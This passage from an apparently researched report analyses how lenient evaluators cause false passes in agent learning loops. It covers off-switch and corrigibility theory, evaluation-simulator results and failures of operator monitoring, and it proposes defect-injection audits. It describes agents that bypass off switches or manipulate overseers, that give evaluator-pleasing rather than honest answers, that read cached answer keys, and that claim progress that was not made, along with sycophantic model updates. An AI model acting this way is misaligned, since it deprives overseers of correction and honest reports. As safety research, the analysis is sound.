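Leakier tasks had a higher share of false passes during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80 for the main model and 0.81 and 0.70 for the others. For the main model, false passes made up 45.9% of rewarded programs on tasks the audit had flagged, compared with 2.1% on the rest. This agrees with the finding that the errors existed before training. Zhang estimates that repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of the false passes, though some of those repairs would be to the extra tests.

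The audit misses leaks on tasks that the untrained model rarely solves. If only one program passes the original tests and it happens to be correct, the task appears to have no leak. Programs written during training later exposed leaks in 74 tasks that the audit had cleared.

The audit predicts where false passes will occur, but not how much harm they will do. When the main model trained on the leaky suite, its score on new tasks with leaky original tests improved 1.6 points less, but a second model showed a difference of 1.4 points in the opposite direction. The audit also needs a stricter evaluator for comparison. Programmers can create one by generating more unit tests, but a reference-free task may have nothing equivalent.

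### The theory of corrupted rewards

The need for a second source of information has a theoretical basis that predates this work. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that moves between states by choosing actions and receives a reward in each state. They add a corruption function *C*, which turns the true reward *r* in state *s* into the reward the agent observes:

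observed reward = *C*ₛ(*r*)

In one example, a cleaning robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. The true reward for standing there is low, but the robot receives only the sensor's reading. The same model describes false passes if each state represents an answer and the observed reward represents the evaluator's verdict on it.

Everitt and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem for this problem. They measure an agent by its regret, which is how much less true reward it gets than the best possible behaviour would. If the true rewards and the corruption can take any form, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst agent.

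The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image. In the mirror world, a state with true reward *r* has true reward 1 − *r* instead, but the corruption reverses the change, so the agent observes the same rewards in both worlds. It therefore behaves the same way in both, and any true reward it gains in one it loses in the other.

A judge's verdicts have the same ambiguity. Suppose 30% of answers are right, α = 0.2 and β = 0.1. The judge passes 41% of all answers. It would pass the same answers if right and wrong were swapped, so that 70% were right, α = 0.9 and β = 0.8. Training helps in the first case, where α + β is 0.3, and does harm in the second, where it is 1.7. An operator can't tell the two cases apart from the verdicts alone and needs outside knowledge, even if it is only that the judge is right more often than not.

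Limited knowledge may not be enough, however. Everitt and colleagues construct an easy environment in which the agent can move freely, most states have a decent reward, and at most two rewards are corrupt. An agent that maximises the observed reward can still choose a corrupt state forever, and so can an agent that knows about the corruption and tries to infer the true reward. If 100 states might have corrupt rewards, either agent can lose 0.99 of a possible reward of 1 at every step.

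The difficulty is that the agent learns about a state only from that state, so nothing ever contradicts a false report. The paper's remedy, decoupled feedback, lets the agent learn about a state's reward from other states as well. If at most *q* sources are corrupt (here *q* is a count, not a pass rate), the agent can learn the true reward of every state that it can check in one of two ways:

- from at least one source that it knows to be sound
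- from more than 2*q* sources, because the honest ones then outvote the corrupt ones

Three sources are enough if at most one is corrupt. The guarantee fails if a shared weakness corrupts more sources than expected, which is likely with LLM judges. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading judges provide only about as much information as two independent votes. Everitt and colleagues warn that their assumption suits faulty sensors better than evaluators who misjudge the work.

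A source of correct verdicts can help even if the agent consults it only occasionally. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty verifier with the correct one at regular intervals. Where accuracy had levelled off under the faulty verifier alone, using the correct verifier on one training step in ten restored most of the lost improvement. Where the model had collapsed, one step in ten only slowed the collapse, and preventing it required the correct verifier on every other step. In most cases the model kept the habit that the faulty verifier rewarded and learned to combine it with correct answers.

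## Can evaluation errors also disable correction by humans?

A person can correct an agent directly, by stopping it before it does something harmful or by asking it what is true. Both depend on evaluation, because a person who vetoes actions can misjudge them, and an agent learns how to answer questions from people's verdicts on its earlier answers. Most of the research on these two kinds of correction is mathematical and concerns idealised agents that always choose the option with the highest expected value.

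### Why an agent might want an off switch

The standard model comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*. An agent is considering an action but doesn't know how much it is worth to the person it works for. It has three options:

- act at once and bypass the person
- propose the action and wait, so that the person can allow it or switch the agent off
- switch itself off, which is worth zero

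The person knows the action's value, and the agent wants whatever is best for the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the other options. If the action could turn out either good or bad, waiting is strictly better, because the person's decision gives the agent information it lacks. A switch that went off at random would give the agent no information, so the agent would have no reason to keep the switch working.

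Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. Waiting for a person who never makes mistakes is worth 6 on average, because the person allows the action only when it is good.

Now suppose the person approves a bad action with probability α and vetoes a good one with probability β. Waiting is then worth 6(1 − β) − 4α, which is more than 2 only if

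4(1 − α) > 6β

The left side is the loss that correct vetoes prevent, and the right side is the gain that mistaken vetoes prevent. If β is zero, waiting is better for every α below 1, so leniency alone doesn't give the agent a reason to bypass the person. But leniency does make the switch less useful because, as with retirement, the mechanism is intact and rarely acts. At α = 0.9, the agent still waits for approval, but the person stops only one bad action in ten.

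Mistaken vetoes make bypassing the person attractive. The table shows the highest β at which waiting is still worthwhile, for an action worth +10 or −10.

| Chance that the action is good | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 67% | 33% | 7% |
| 0.90 | 11% | 6% | 1% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

A confident agent tolerates few mistaken vetoes, and even fewer if the person is also lenient. Sometimes this is right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But they warn that an agent overconfident about the value of its actions will be hard to correct.

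Their own model of human error uses a single number for how irrational the person is. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows different error rates for good and bad actions, as in the calculation above.

### Costs, repetition and missing information

The off-switch game is an example of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a framework in which an agent serves a person's preferences while learning them from the person's behaviour. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) shows that small changes to the game can remove the agent's reason to defer.

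One change to the model is to count the time and effort a question takes from the person. In the example above, with β = 0 and α = 0.9, waiting is worth only 0.4 more than acting at once. If the question's burden on the person exceeds 0.4, the agent does better by not asking. A lenient person can therefore lose the chance to veto anything, though leniency would never have this effect if asking took no time or effort.

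Another change is to repeat the game. An agent told to switch off in the first of 100 rounds could use the other 99 to find a better action, so it stays on and proposes something else. Freedman and Gleave solve this by letting the person answer "wait", which rejects the proposal without ending the game.

The agent also has to know how often the person makes mistakes. If it assumes the person is always right, it will treat every approval as proof that the action is good. In the example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0, a quarter of approved actions are bad. The agent would be certain that these were good too, and would gain nothing by asking about them again.

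Even a perfectly rational person can have high error rates if they lack information. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an assistant that has code for deleting a person's files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the assistant knows which system the code works on. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

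| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old system | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best policy is to veto the code on the old system and approve it on the new one, which is worth 1 on average. When the code is for the old system, this policy is wrong on both systems, because it vetoes the run worth +3 and approves the run worth −1. For that code, α and β are both 1. The assistant does better to run that code without asking and to ask only about code for the new system, which raises the average to 1.75. Garber and colleagues also prove that giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less.

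The agents in these games want what is best for the person. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) instead considers an agent that regards its goal as settled and sees no value in being corrected. Any chance of a veto lowers its expected success, so it gains by making vetoes less likely, either by disabling the switch or by influencing the people who control it. Such an agent benefits from raising the error rate α, which would leave the switch in place but unused. Clark acknowledges that researchers disagree about whether real agents hold their goals in this way.

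### How a modelling error can make an agent ignore the switch

An agent can be uncertain about a person's preferences and still ignore a shutdown instruction if its model of those preferences is wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) demonstrates this with a game in which the agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ. The person's preference, θ, is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Only the person knows its value, and they tell the agent what to do.

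In 10% of games, a programming mistake reverses a sign, so the agent calculates the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ.

| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | +1 | +1 |
| Risky action, true value | +2 | −50 |
| Risky action, value according to the faulty agent | +2 | +54 |

The faulty agent prefers the risky action for both values of θ, so no instruction can change its choice. In 5% of games, the agent is faulty and θ is 1, and the person loses 50. Even if the person gives the best possible instructions, the average result is −1.05.

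Carey then adds an off switch that the person can use after the agent has chosen the risky action but before it does any harm. If the agent decides for itself whether to obey, the switch doesn't help. Under the faulty function, the person never has a good reason to use it, so the agent treats the instruction as a mistake. The agent's remaining uncertainty about θ doesn't affect its decision because it expects the risky action to be good whatever θ is.

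Forcing the agent to obey the switch does help. The person can order the safe action and then use the switch if the agent ignores the order. This strategy is worth 1 with a sound agent and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But it doesn't protect the person if the agent can reach the risky outcome by a route where the switch doesn't work.

Rewarding the agent for shutting down doesn't reliably solve this problem. With a large reward, even a sound agent shuts down and does nothing useful. A reward that exactly compensates the agent for what it would lose works if avoiding the switch makes the agent slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding it makes the agent slightly better off.

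### Would a wider prior help?

One reply is to give the agent a wider prior that includes the possibility that its reward function has the wrong sign. This would work in Carey's example. If the faulty agent gave the correct function a probability of just 1%, a single shutdown instruction would stop it, because a person is much more likely to give that instruction if the correct function applies. (This figure is a calculation from Carey's setup, not one of his results.) But if the agent gave the correct function zero probability, no number of instructions would stop it.

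A commenter on Freedman and Gleave's post similarly argued that human mistakes do little damage if the agent models exactly how the person errs and its prior covers the person's true values. One of the authors agreed that errors in the agent's model of the person are a severe problem, but thought it impossible to eliminate them all.

Carey answers that designers would need a prior that covers everything that could matter. Reasoning over every possible world and set of values takes far too much computation, and the shortcuts that make it feasible can introduce new errors.

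The error may also be one that a wider prior over values can't fix. In another of Carey's examples, the agent can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and records both as the same action. The person always chooses the good one. The agent predicts the person's choices perfectly, so testing its predictions doesn't reveal the error. But when it acts alone, it always performs the bad action, so it never shuts down if shutting down is the good action.

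Carey therefore argues for a small shutdown module that programmers can verify and that works even if the rest of the system is faulty. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, takes a related approach by making deference a separate objective that takes priority over the agent's task. Neither design corrects the person's own mistakes, so an agent that always defers will still carry out bad actions that a lenient person approves.

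### Asking the agent what it knows

A person who can't tell whether an action is safe could ask the agent. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu of the research group ARC explain why it is hard to get a truthful answer. An AI system might tamper with security cameras so that everything looks fine on screen. The system could know about the tampering, but people who see only the camera images couldn't reward it for reporting the truth.

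Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, study this problem with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show what affects what. One of their examples is an agent that learns to report whether programs are correct. The diagram has four main parts:

- the truth about whether the program is correct
- the agent's answer, based on what the agent can observe
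- the evaluator's verdict on the program, based on what the evaluator can observe
- the reward, which is 1 if the answer matches the verdict and 0 if it doesn't

If the evaluator can't observe the truth directly, the reward depends on the truth only through the evaluator's best guess. Friedl and colleagues call an answer honest if the agent considers it the most likely to be true. An agent that instead gives the answer the evaluator would believe is an "evaluation simulator".

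The evaluator makes a learnable mistake if its most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth, given what the agent can observe. An agent is robustly capable if it always finds the policy with the highest expected reward, even when conditions change. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes a learnable mistake during training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. The agent is rewarded for matching the evaluator, so its best policy is to predict the evaluator's verdict.

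Suppose the agent recognises a type of program that is correct only 25% of the time. The evaluator accepts every correct program of this type and 60% of the incorrect ones.

| Agent's answer | How often it is true | How often it earns the reward |
|---|---|---|
| "Correct" | 25% | 70% |
| "Incorrect" | 75% | 30% |

The 70% is the observed pass rate *q*, and the agent does better by giving the false answer once *q* exceeds 0.5. The calculation is the same as for *Ratchet*'s rule, with a cutoff of 0.5 instead of 0.45. With β = 0, the limit on α is 0.33 in this example and 0.5 if every program of this type is wrong. More training data only makes the agent better at predicting the evaluator. Under symmetric noise below 50%, the honest answer still earns more reward. This fits Friedl and colleagues' remark that an agent may still have an incentive to be honest if the evaluator's mistakes are unpredictable.

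As with skills, a low average α offers no protection if the evaluator often misjudges one type of program that the agent can recognise.

A second theorem covers evaluators that make no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. The honest agent and the evaluation simulator then earn the same rewards in training, so a training method that treats equally capable agents alike may produce either one. As in the corrupted-reward problem, the observed rewards fit more than one explanation. The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it doesn't show that simulators are likely. A real training method may happen to favour honest agents, and the theorem doesn't cover methods that also examine the agent's internal workings.

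### From idealised agents to real ones

A lenient judge disables *Ratchet*'s retirement rule through simple counting, without the agent needing to predict the judge or understand its incentives. Zhang and colleagues observed retirement fail in running agents. The results on off switches and honest answers are theorems about ideal agents, so how far they apply to real systems depends on their assumptions.

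Robust capability is the strongest assumption in Friedl and colleagues' first theorem. Real training doesn't always find the policy with the highest reward. Egashira and colleagues' models learned to exploit a verifier that rewarded the word "python", but Zhang's models did not learn to exploit gaps in real unit tests, even though this would have earned more reward.

The theorem's conclusion is also less sweeping than it sounds, because Friedl and colleagues call an agent honest only if all its answers are honest. If the evaluator misjudges just one rare type of program, every robustly capable agent counts as dishonest, even if it tells the truth about all other programs.

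The written proof also has a gap. It relies on an earlier result that applies only when the agent's observations determine the true answer, a condition the theorem doesn't include. The gap can probably be closed, because an agent with a sufficiently accurate model of the world would still identify the most likely answer whenever one answer is clearly more likely than the rest.

Another assumption is that the agent has beliefs researchers can describe in the same terms as their own. *Two challenges for ELK*, an earlier critique of ARC's project, points out that an AI system's beliefs are hard to distinguish from its other internal representations. If a system has no clear beliefs, it may be impossible to say whether its answers are honest. But it would still have an incentive to repeat the evaluator's mistakes, because that incentive depends only on the rewards.

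The theorem also assumes that the agent's answer does not affect the evaluator's verdict. This is unrealistic for judges that rely on the agent's own account of its work, as Sun and colleagues' computer-use judges did. An agent that can influence its evaluator has more ways to earn rewards for false answers, since it can cause the evaluator's mistakes as well as predict them.

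## Why do ordinary monitors show nothing?

Operators could correct or replace a judge they knew was lenient, but they rarely check all of an agent's work themselves. Instead, they watch the agent's pass rate, occasionally compare the judge's verdicts with human labels, read the failures the judge reports, and look for stable results and steady activity. A lenient judge can leave all of these looking normal and even improve some of them.

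### The pass rate comes from the same judge

A dashboard for a reference-free task usually shows the observed pass rate, because nobody knows the true one. False passes count toward the observed rate, so it can rise while the true rate falls. For example, the skill that made failures more convincing lowered the true pass rate from 0.50 to 0.30, but a dashboard would have shown a rise from 0.55 to 0.65.

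Held-out cases don't expose a judge's bias if the same judge grades them and the training cases. PROCTOR, the prompt-rewriting system in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, warns when the pass rate rises on training cases but not on held-out ones. This can catch an agent that has memorised its training cases. But a style of writing that earns false passes from the judge on one set will earn them on the other, so both rates will rise together without triggering the warning.

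A pass rate can mislead even when the verdicts are right. In another of Wahi's cases, agents found cached answer keys in their working environment and read them. They passed 100% of the tests, although their true capability was 68%. A grader that compares answers with the key will pass any answer copied from it.

### One bad skill hardly moves the average

Suppose an agent uses 50 skills equally often, so each accounts for 2% of its attempts. If one skill lowers success on its tasks by 30 points, the overall pass rate falls by only 0.6 points. *Ratchet* measured progress on 40 held-out tasks, where a single task is worth 2.5 points, so an operator could not distinguish such a fall from chance. This may partly explain why output quality mostly held steady after retirement stopped in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

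A single skill's benefits and harms can also cancel out. *Not All Skills Help* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured each skill's contribution by hiding skills from agents at random. Individual skills routinely helped on some types of task and hurt on others, and these effects cancelled in the aggregate. For example, if a skill raises scores by 20 points on half of its tasks and lowers them by 20 points on the other half, its average contribution is zero. Even with a perfect grader, the harm would not show up in the overall pass rate or the skill's average gain.

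### High agreement can hide a high false-pass rate

Developers often validate a judge by asking people to label a sample of outputs and counting how often the judge agrees with them. If the labels are correct, the agreement rate is

agreement = (1 − β)*p* + (1 − α)(1 − *p*)

The false-pass rate affects only the second term, which is small when most outputs are good. The table compares two hypothetical judges.

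| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| False-pass rate α | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| False-fail rate β | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Agreement when 90% of outputs are good | 93.2% | 90.5% |
| Agreement when 50% of outputs are good | 74.0% | 92.5% |
| Observed pass rate of a skill with *p* = 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.26 |

When 90% of outputs are good, the lenient judge agrees with the labels more often than the other judge, even though it passes half of all failures. A judge that passed everything would still agree with the labels 90% of the time. An operator who chose between the two judges by agreement rate would pick the lenient one, and *Ratchet*'s rule would then keep a skill that fails three times in four.

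Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement that corrects for chance, ranks these judges correctly. But the lenient judge scores 0.56 and the strict one 0.62, a small difference given that their false-pass rates differ by a factor of ten.

Agreement also rises as the agent improves, even if the judge doesn't change. The lenient judge's agreement goes from 74% to 93% as the share of good outputs grows from 50% to 90%. A better agent also makes α harder to measure. When 90% of outputs are good, a sample of 200 would contain only about 20 failures, and if the judge passed 10 of them, the 95% interval for α would run from 0.27 to 0.73.

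*EvoSpatial* is more informative than most validation reports because it lists the acceptance of unsupported work separately. Across skills and the small programs its agent writes, the judge agreed with people on 85.3% of cases, and unsupported acceptance was 8.0%. The paper doesn't specify the denominator for the second figure. If it is the number of unsupported applications, α is 8%. If it is the number of all cases, and a quarter of those were unsupported, α is 32%.

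An agent can also lose reports of failure without any false passes. The *EvoSpatial* judge labels each use of a skill as supported, contradicted or inconclusive, and inconclusive cases don't affect the skill's reliability. Reliability is otherwise the same smoothed success rate as in *From Memory to Skills*. A skill with three supported and seven contradicted uses has a reliability of 0.33. If the judge labelled the seven failures inconclusive instead, the reliability would be 0.80. An audit that counted only false passes would find nothing wrong. Ignoring inconclusive cases is still a reasonable choice, because counting them as failures would penalise skills for missing evidence.

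The human labels may also not represent a single correct answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, examined rating tasks in which more than one answer is reasonable. The usual method makes each person choose one answer and then combines the choices into a single label. When two answers seem equally defensible, people and judges may choose differently, so the agreement rate partly measures how they break ties.

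Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial models as judges of toxic language. The judge chosen by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one they chose after allowing for multiple reasonable answers. They also recommend checking the decisions that result from ratings, such as which outputs a filter blocks. For a skill-learning agent, that would mean checking whether the judge's verdicts lead the agent to retire the same skills as human verdicts would. The experiment didn't cover agents, but people can disagree just as much about whether a market report is good enough to pass as about whether a comment is toxic.

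### Reviewing only reported failures

An operator with limited time may review only the outputs that the judge fails. This can reveal false fails but never a false pass.

Medical researchers call the resulting error verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* illustrates it with the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. A biopsy can confirm the disease, but doctors recommend one only if the PSA level is above a threshold such as 4 ng/ml, so they have little information about how many men below the threshold have cancer.

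If researchers calculate a diagnostic test's accuracy only from patients who had the confirming examination, they overestimate its sensitivity (the share of diseased patients it detects) and underestimate its specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* describes both effects. For a judge that looks for failures, sensitivity is 1 − α and specificity is 1 − β.

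The agent that invented figures in its market reports shows how large the error can be. It wrote 100 reports, of which 70 were bad. The judge gave failing grades to 28 of the bad reports and 3 of the good ones. The table shows what an operator would calculate after reviewing only the 31 reports that failed.

| | From the reported failures | True rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bad reports that the judge catches | 28 of 28 (100%) | 28 of 70 (40%) |
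| Good reports that the judge passes | 0 of 3 (0%) | 27 of 30 (90%) |

Few operators would take the 0% literally, but the only mistakes they find are the three good reports that the judge wrongly failed. If they adjust the judge's instructions after each review, they only have reasons to make it more lenient.

Some learning loops have the same bias. PROCTOR's Critic, the model that diagnoses problems, receives only the training cases that failed. If an edit breaks a case but the judge still passes it, the Critic never receives that case. *Ratchet*'s critic also reviews only failed attempts. This is efficient when the grader is a good set of unit tests, but when the grader is a lenient judge, the failures it wrongly passes go unexamined.

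Reviewing the passes by a weaker standard can be just as misleading. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, only 57 had angiography, the reference test. For the other 74, the researchers relied on finding no later evidence of an embolism. Using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high.

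An operator does something similar when they check reported failures by hand but assume that passed reports are good unless a customer complains. The customer may never discover that a figure in the report was invented.

Statistical corrections exist, but they require checking a sample of the passed reports, and they become unreliable when the sample contains few bad ones. Suppose a judge passes 1,000 reports and correctly fails 50, and an operator checks 20 of the passes. If one of the 20 is bad, then an estimated 50 bad reports passed, which puts α at 50%. The estimate would be zero if none were bad and 67% if two were.

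Trained researchers have often overlooked verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals. Another review covered 145 investigations from 1976 to 1980 and found that 26% had verification bias the investigators hadn't recognised. These figures don't measure how common the bias is among operators of AI agents.

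### Stable results can be consistently wrong

Operators may also trust a judge because its verdicts rarely change when they repeat a test. In Wahi's experiments, rerunning an unchanged test suite typically changed the outcome of at most one case. The *EvoSpatial* judge repeated its verdicts 91.3% of the time.

Repeatability limits random error but doesn't rule out bias. The *EvoSpatial* judge's verdicts differed from people's in 14.7% of cases. If 91.3% is the chance that two of the judge's verdicts on the same case match, random changes can explain at most 8.7 percentage points of this disagreement. Using the most common of many verdicts on each case would still leave at least 6 points.

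A biased evaluator might make an agent's behaviour more stable. Liu (2026), in *Mapping the Evaluation Frontier*, argues that strong evaluator preferences lead an agent to concentrate on fewer strategies, which reduces variation between runs. The measurements then look reliable, although they mainly reflect the evaluator's preferences.

Liu analysed existing experiments in which agents chose among 11 strategies on 16 tasks for 30 rounds. The paper uses three measures:

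- Coupling is the distance between the strategy weights an agent learns with the evaluator and those it learns from the tasks alone. Zero means that the evaluator has no influence.
- Diversity is 1 if the agent gives every strategy equal weight and 0 if it uses only one.
- Relative variation is the standard deviation of the coupling estimate from five runs, divided by its average.

Only five conditions had usable values for all three. The last column multiplies coupling by relative variation to recover the approximate standard deviation.

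| Condition | Coupling | Diversity | Relative variation | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek evaluating itself | 0.03 | 0.99 | 2.42 | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek with Qwen | 0.19 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.19 |
| Ablation "no-S0" | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Ablation "max" | 1.04 | 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Qwen 3.7 | 1.06 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Liu reports a correlation of −0.989 between coupling and diversity. But the five conditions form two clusters, and the correlation mostly reflects the difference between those clusters. All the data come from one research group, and Liu excluded the GPT-4o conditions because that evaluator had no measurable influence.

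The evidence on stability is even weaker. Relative variation is large when coupling is small partly because the calculation divides by coupling. The standard deviation itself doesn't fall as coupling rises, and it is lowest where the evaluator has the least influence. Liu also calculates diversity from weights that agents learned from the tasks alone, so it's unclear how the evaluator could have reduced it. These data don't establish the proposed mechanism, though it is plausible.

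### A busy agent may be making no progress

Activity is also a poor measure of results. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) describes an agent system that ran a consumer web service for about six weeks. One agent directed the work and another carried it out. After each cycle, the system judged its own progress from its transcript and analysis, and accepted the cycle if it had produced a new way of analysing the problem.

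The system completed 61 cycles and accepted all 57 that it evaluated. During that time, visits, sign-ups, payments and search indexing were zero or flat. The system detected that it was stagnating, but it could count this finding as new analysis and accept the cycle. Its behaviour changed only after the operators tied acceptance to outside results.

An operator who counted completed cycles or new analyses would have seen steady progress. In a skill library, cap eviction can mislead in a similar way, because it keeps adding entries to the removal log after retirement has stopped. The field observation is a single anonymous case without a control group, so Park and Choi use it only to motivate an experiment.

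In the experiment, an agent edited a website's sign-up pages to attract more users. A simulator calculated the number of sign-ups from four features: a clear call to action, the size of the page, the number of steps and the length of the text. The agent had no access to the simulator. Park and Choi compared three ways of deciding which changes to keep, testing each in three runs of six cycles.

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56% of the changes failed to increase sign-ups. When the system relied on the agent's own claims, it accepted every change. Sign-ups rose from an average of 33.3 to a peak of 95.0 and then fell to 76.7. In one run, the first three changes raised sign-ups from 33 to 104 and the next three lowered them to 91, but a log would show all six as accepted improvements.

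A stronger model was a better judge but still made many mistakes. It had the full text of the pages, the changes and its earlier verdicts, and was instructed to reject changes by default. Based on the reported rates, it accepted about 4 of 10 harmful changes and 5 of 8 helpful ones. That makes α 0.40 and β 0.375, so 1 − α − β is only about 0.23.

The judge's problem was more a lack of information than leniency. It could calculate the length of the text, for instance, but had no information on how length affected sign-ups in the simulator. When Park and Choi replaced the goal with five requirements that could be checked on the pages themselves, the judge accepted no unproductive changes.

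These results depend on how Park and Choi designed the simulator. They chose how much each feature mattered, and different choices would have changed the error rates. The simulator also rewarded the agent for removing a verification step. The judge objected that this would merely add unverified sign-ups, and a real business might well agree.

### Validation can expire

A judge that was reliable when developers tested it may become unreliable without changing. Dietz, in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* (2026), explains how this can happen in information retrieval, the study of search systems:

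1. Researchers compare a judge with human assessors on existing search systems and find good agreement.
2. Developers build the judge into new systems, for example to rank documents or select training data. This often produces real improvements that people confirm.
3. The new systems increasingly produce what the judge recognises as good, so the judge is no longer independent of what it evaluates.
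4. Scores then partly measure how well a system uses the judge's preferences, and developers may adopt worse systems because they score higher.

Dietz compares this to using BM25, a standard ranking method, to decide which documents are relevant. If BM25's top 20 results define the correct answer, BM25 gets a perfect score without being a perfect search method. Dietz concludes that agreement between judges and people has to be checked again as systems change. The paper is an argument based on earlier studies and doesn't measure how quickly agreement declines.

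Retiring skills from a skill library can produce the same effect. Suppose the judge passes 10% of the failures caused by half of an agent's bad skills and 60% of the failures caused by the other half. All the bad skills have a true pass rate of 0.25, the agent uses them equally often, and β is zero. The average α for these skills is 0.35.

The observed pass rates are 0.325 for the first group and 0.70 for the second. *Ratchet*'s rule eventually retires the first group and keeps the second, so α for the remaining bad skills is 0.60. The judge hasn't changed, but the agent has removed the skills whose failures the judge was good at detecting. A validation study from before the retirements would therefore overstate how safe the judge now is.

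The judge can also change. Liu reports that GPT-4o had a strong influence on agents' strategies in May 2026, with a coupling of about 1.18, but no measurable influence in June. Liu attributes the difference to a change in the version OpenAI served through its API. An operator who had validated the May version would have known little about the June version.

Dietz argues that human judgment is different because developers can't build it into a system in the same way. But developers can train a model on recorded human reactions, and those reactions can have their own bias.

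### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's review.

OpenAI trains its models with a combination of reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the user ratings probably made the problem worse, because they can favour agreeable answers.

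In this report's terms, a thumbs-up for a flattering but bad answer is a false pass. The ratings still contained useful information, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users' mistakes were not random. OpenAI's earlier and shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

The company had several checks before release:

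| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations on fixed sets of tests | Generally good, including tests of behaviour |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Specific test for sycophancy | None in the release process |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off |

The user trial was not independent of training. OpenAI's trials use measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. If the new reward trained the model to please users in the moment, the model would score better in a trial that measured whether it pleased them. OpenAI says only that the trials lacked the right signals, but a likely reason is that their measures overlapped with the training reward.

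The expert testers came closest to finding the problem. They did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether these subjective impressions justified holding back an update with positive measured results. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

The account is limited as evidence. It comes from the company responsible, which gives no figures for any of the tests and calls its explanation of the cause an early assessment. Because the update combined several changes, the account also can't show how much the user ratings contributed.

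The launch review failed to stop the update, but OpenAI could still reverse it. After two days of monitoring that included user feedback, the company concluded on Sunday, April 27, that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

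## Which tests reveal a disabled correction?

An operator can test a judge for false passes by giving it work whose correct verdict is already known and counting its mistakes, since the judge's verdicts alone don't show which passes are false. The operator can test the whole learning loop in a similar way, by planting a bad skill or adding a case that no honest agent can pass.

### The defect-injection audit

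In *The Blind Curator*, Zhang and colleagues propose a defect-injection audit as a cheap way to find out, before deployment, whether a judge is too lenient for skill retirement to work. For a report-writing agent, such an audit could work like this:

1. Collect reports that people have checked and found good.
2. Copy each report and plant one serious fault in the copy, such as a figure that the data doesn't support.
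3. Give the judge the copies and the originals in random order, with the same instructions and supporting material as in the learning loop.
4. Calculate the share of faulty copies that pass, which estimates the false-pass rate α, and the share of originals that fail, which estimates the false-fail rate β.
5. Compare α, including its margin of error, with the limit for the retirement rule in use.

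The originals matter because a judge that failed everything would otherwise get a perfect result.

If the judge passes 10 of 50 faulty copies, the estimate of α is 0.20, with a 95% interval of about 0.11 to 0.33. The table compares this interval with the limits for *Ratchet*'s 45% rule, assuming β is zero.

| True pass rate of the skill | Limit on α | What the agent does in the long run |
|---|---|---|
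| 0 | 0.45 | Retires it |
| 0.25 | 0.27 | Undecided, because the limit lies inside the interval |
| 0.40 | 0.08 | Keeps it |

To settle the middle row, the operator would need about 170 planted faults if a fifth of them continued to pass.

Fewer faults are enough when the judge catches them all. If α equaled the limit *L*, the chance that none of *n* faults passed would be (1 − *L*)ⁿ. The operator needs enough faults to bring this chance below 5%. For a limit of 0.05, that takes 59 faults, since 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.048.

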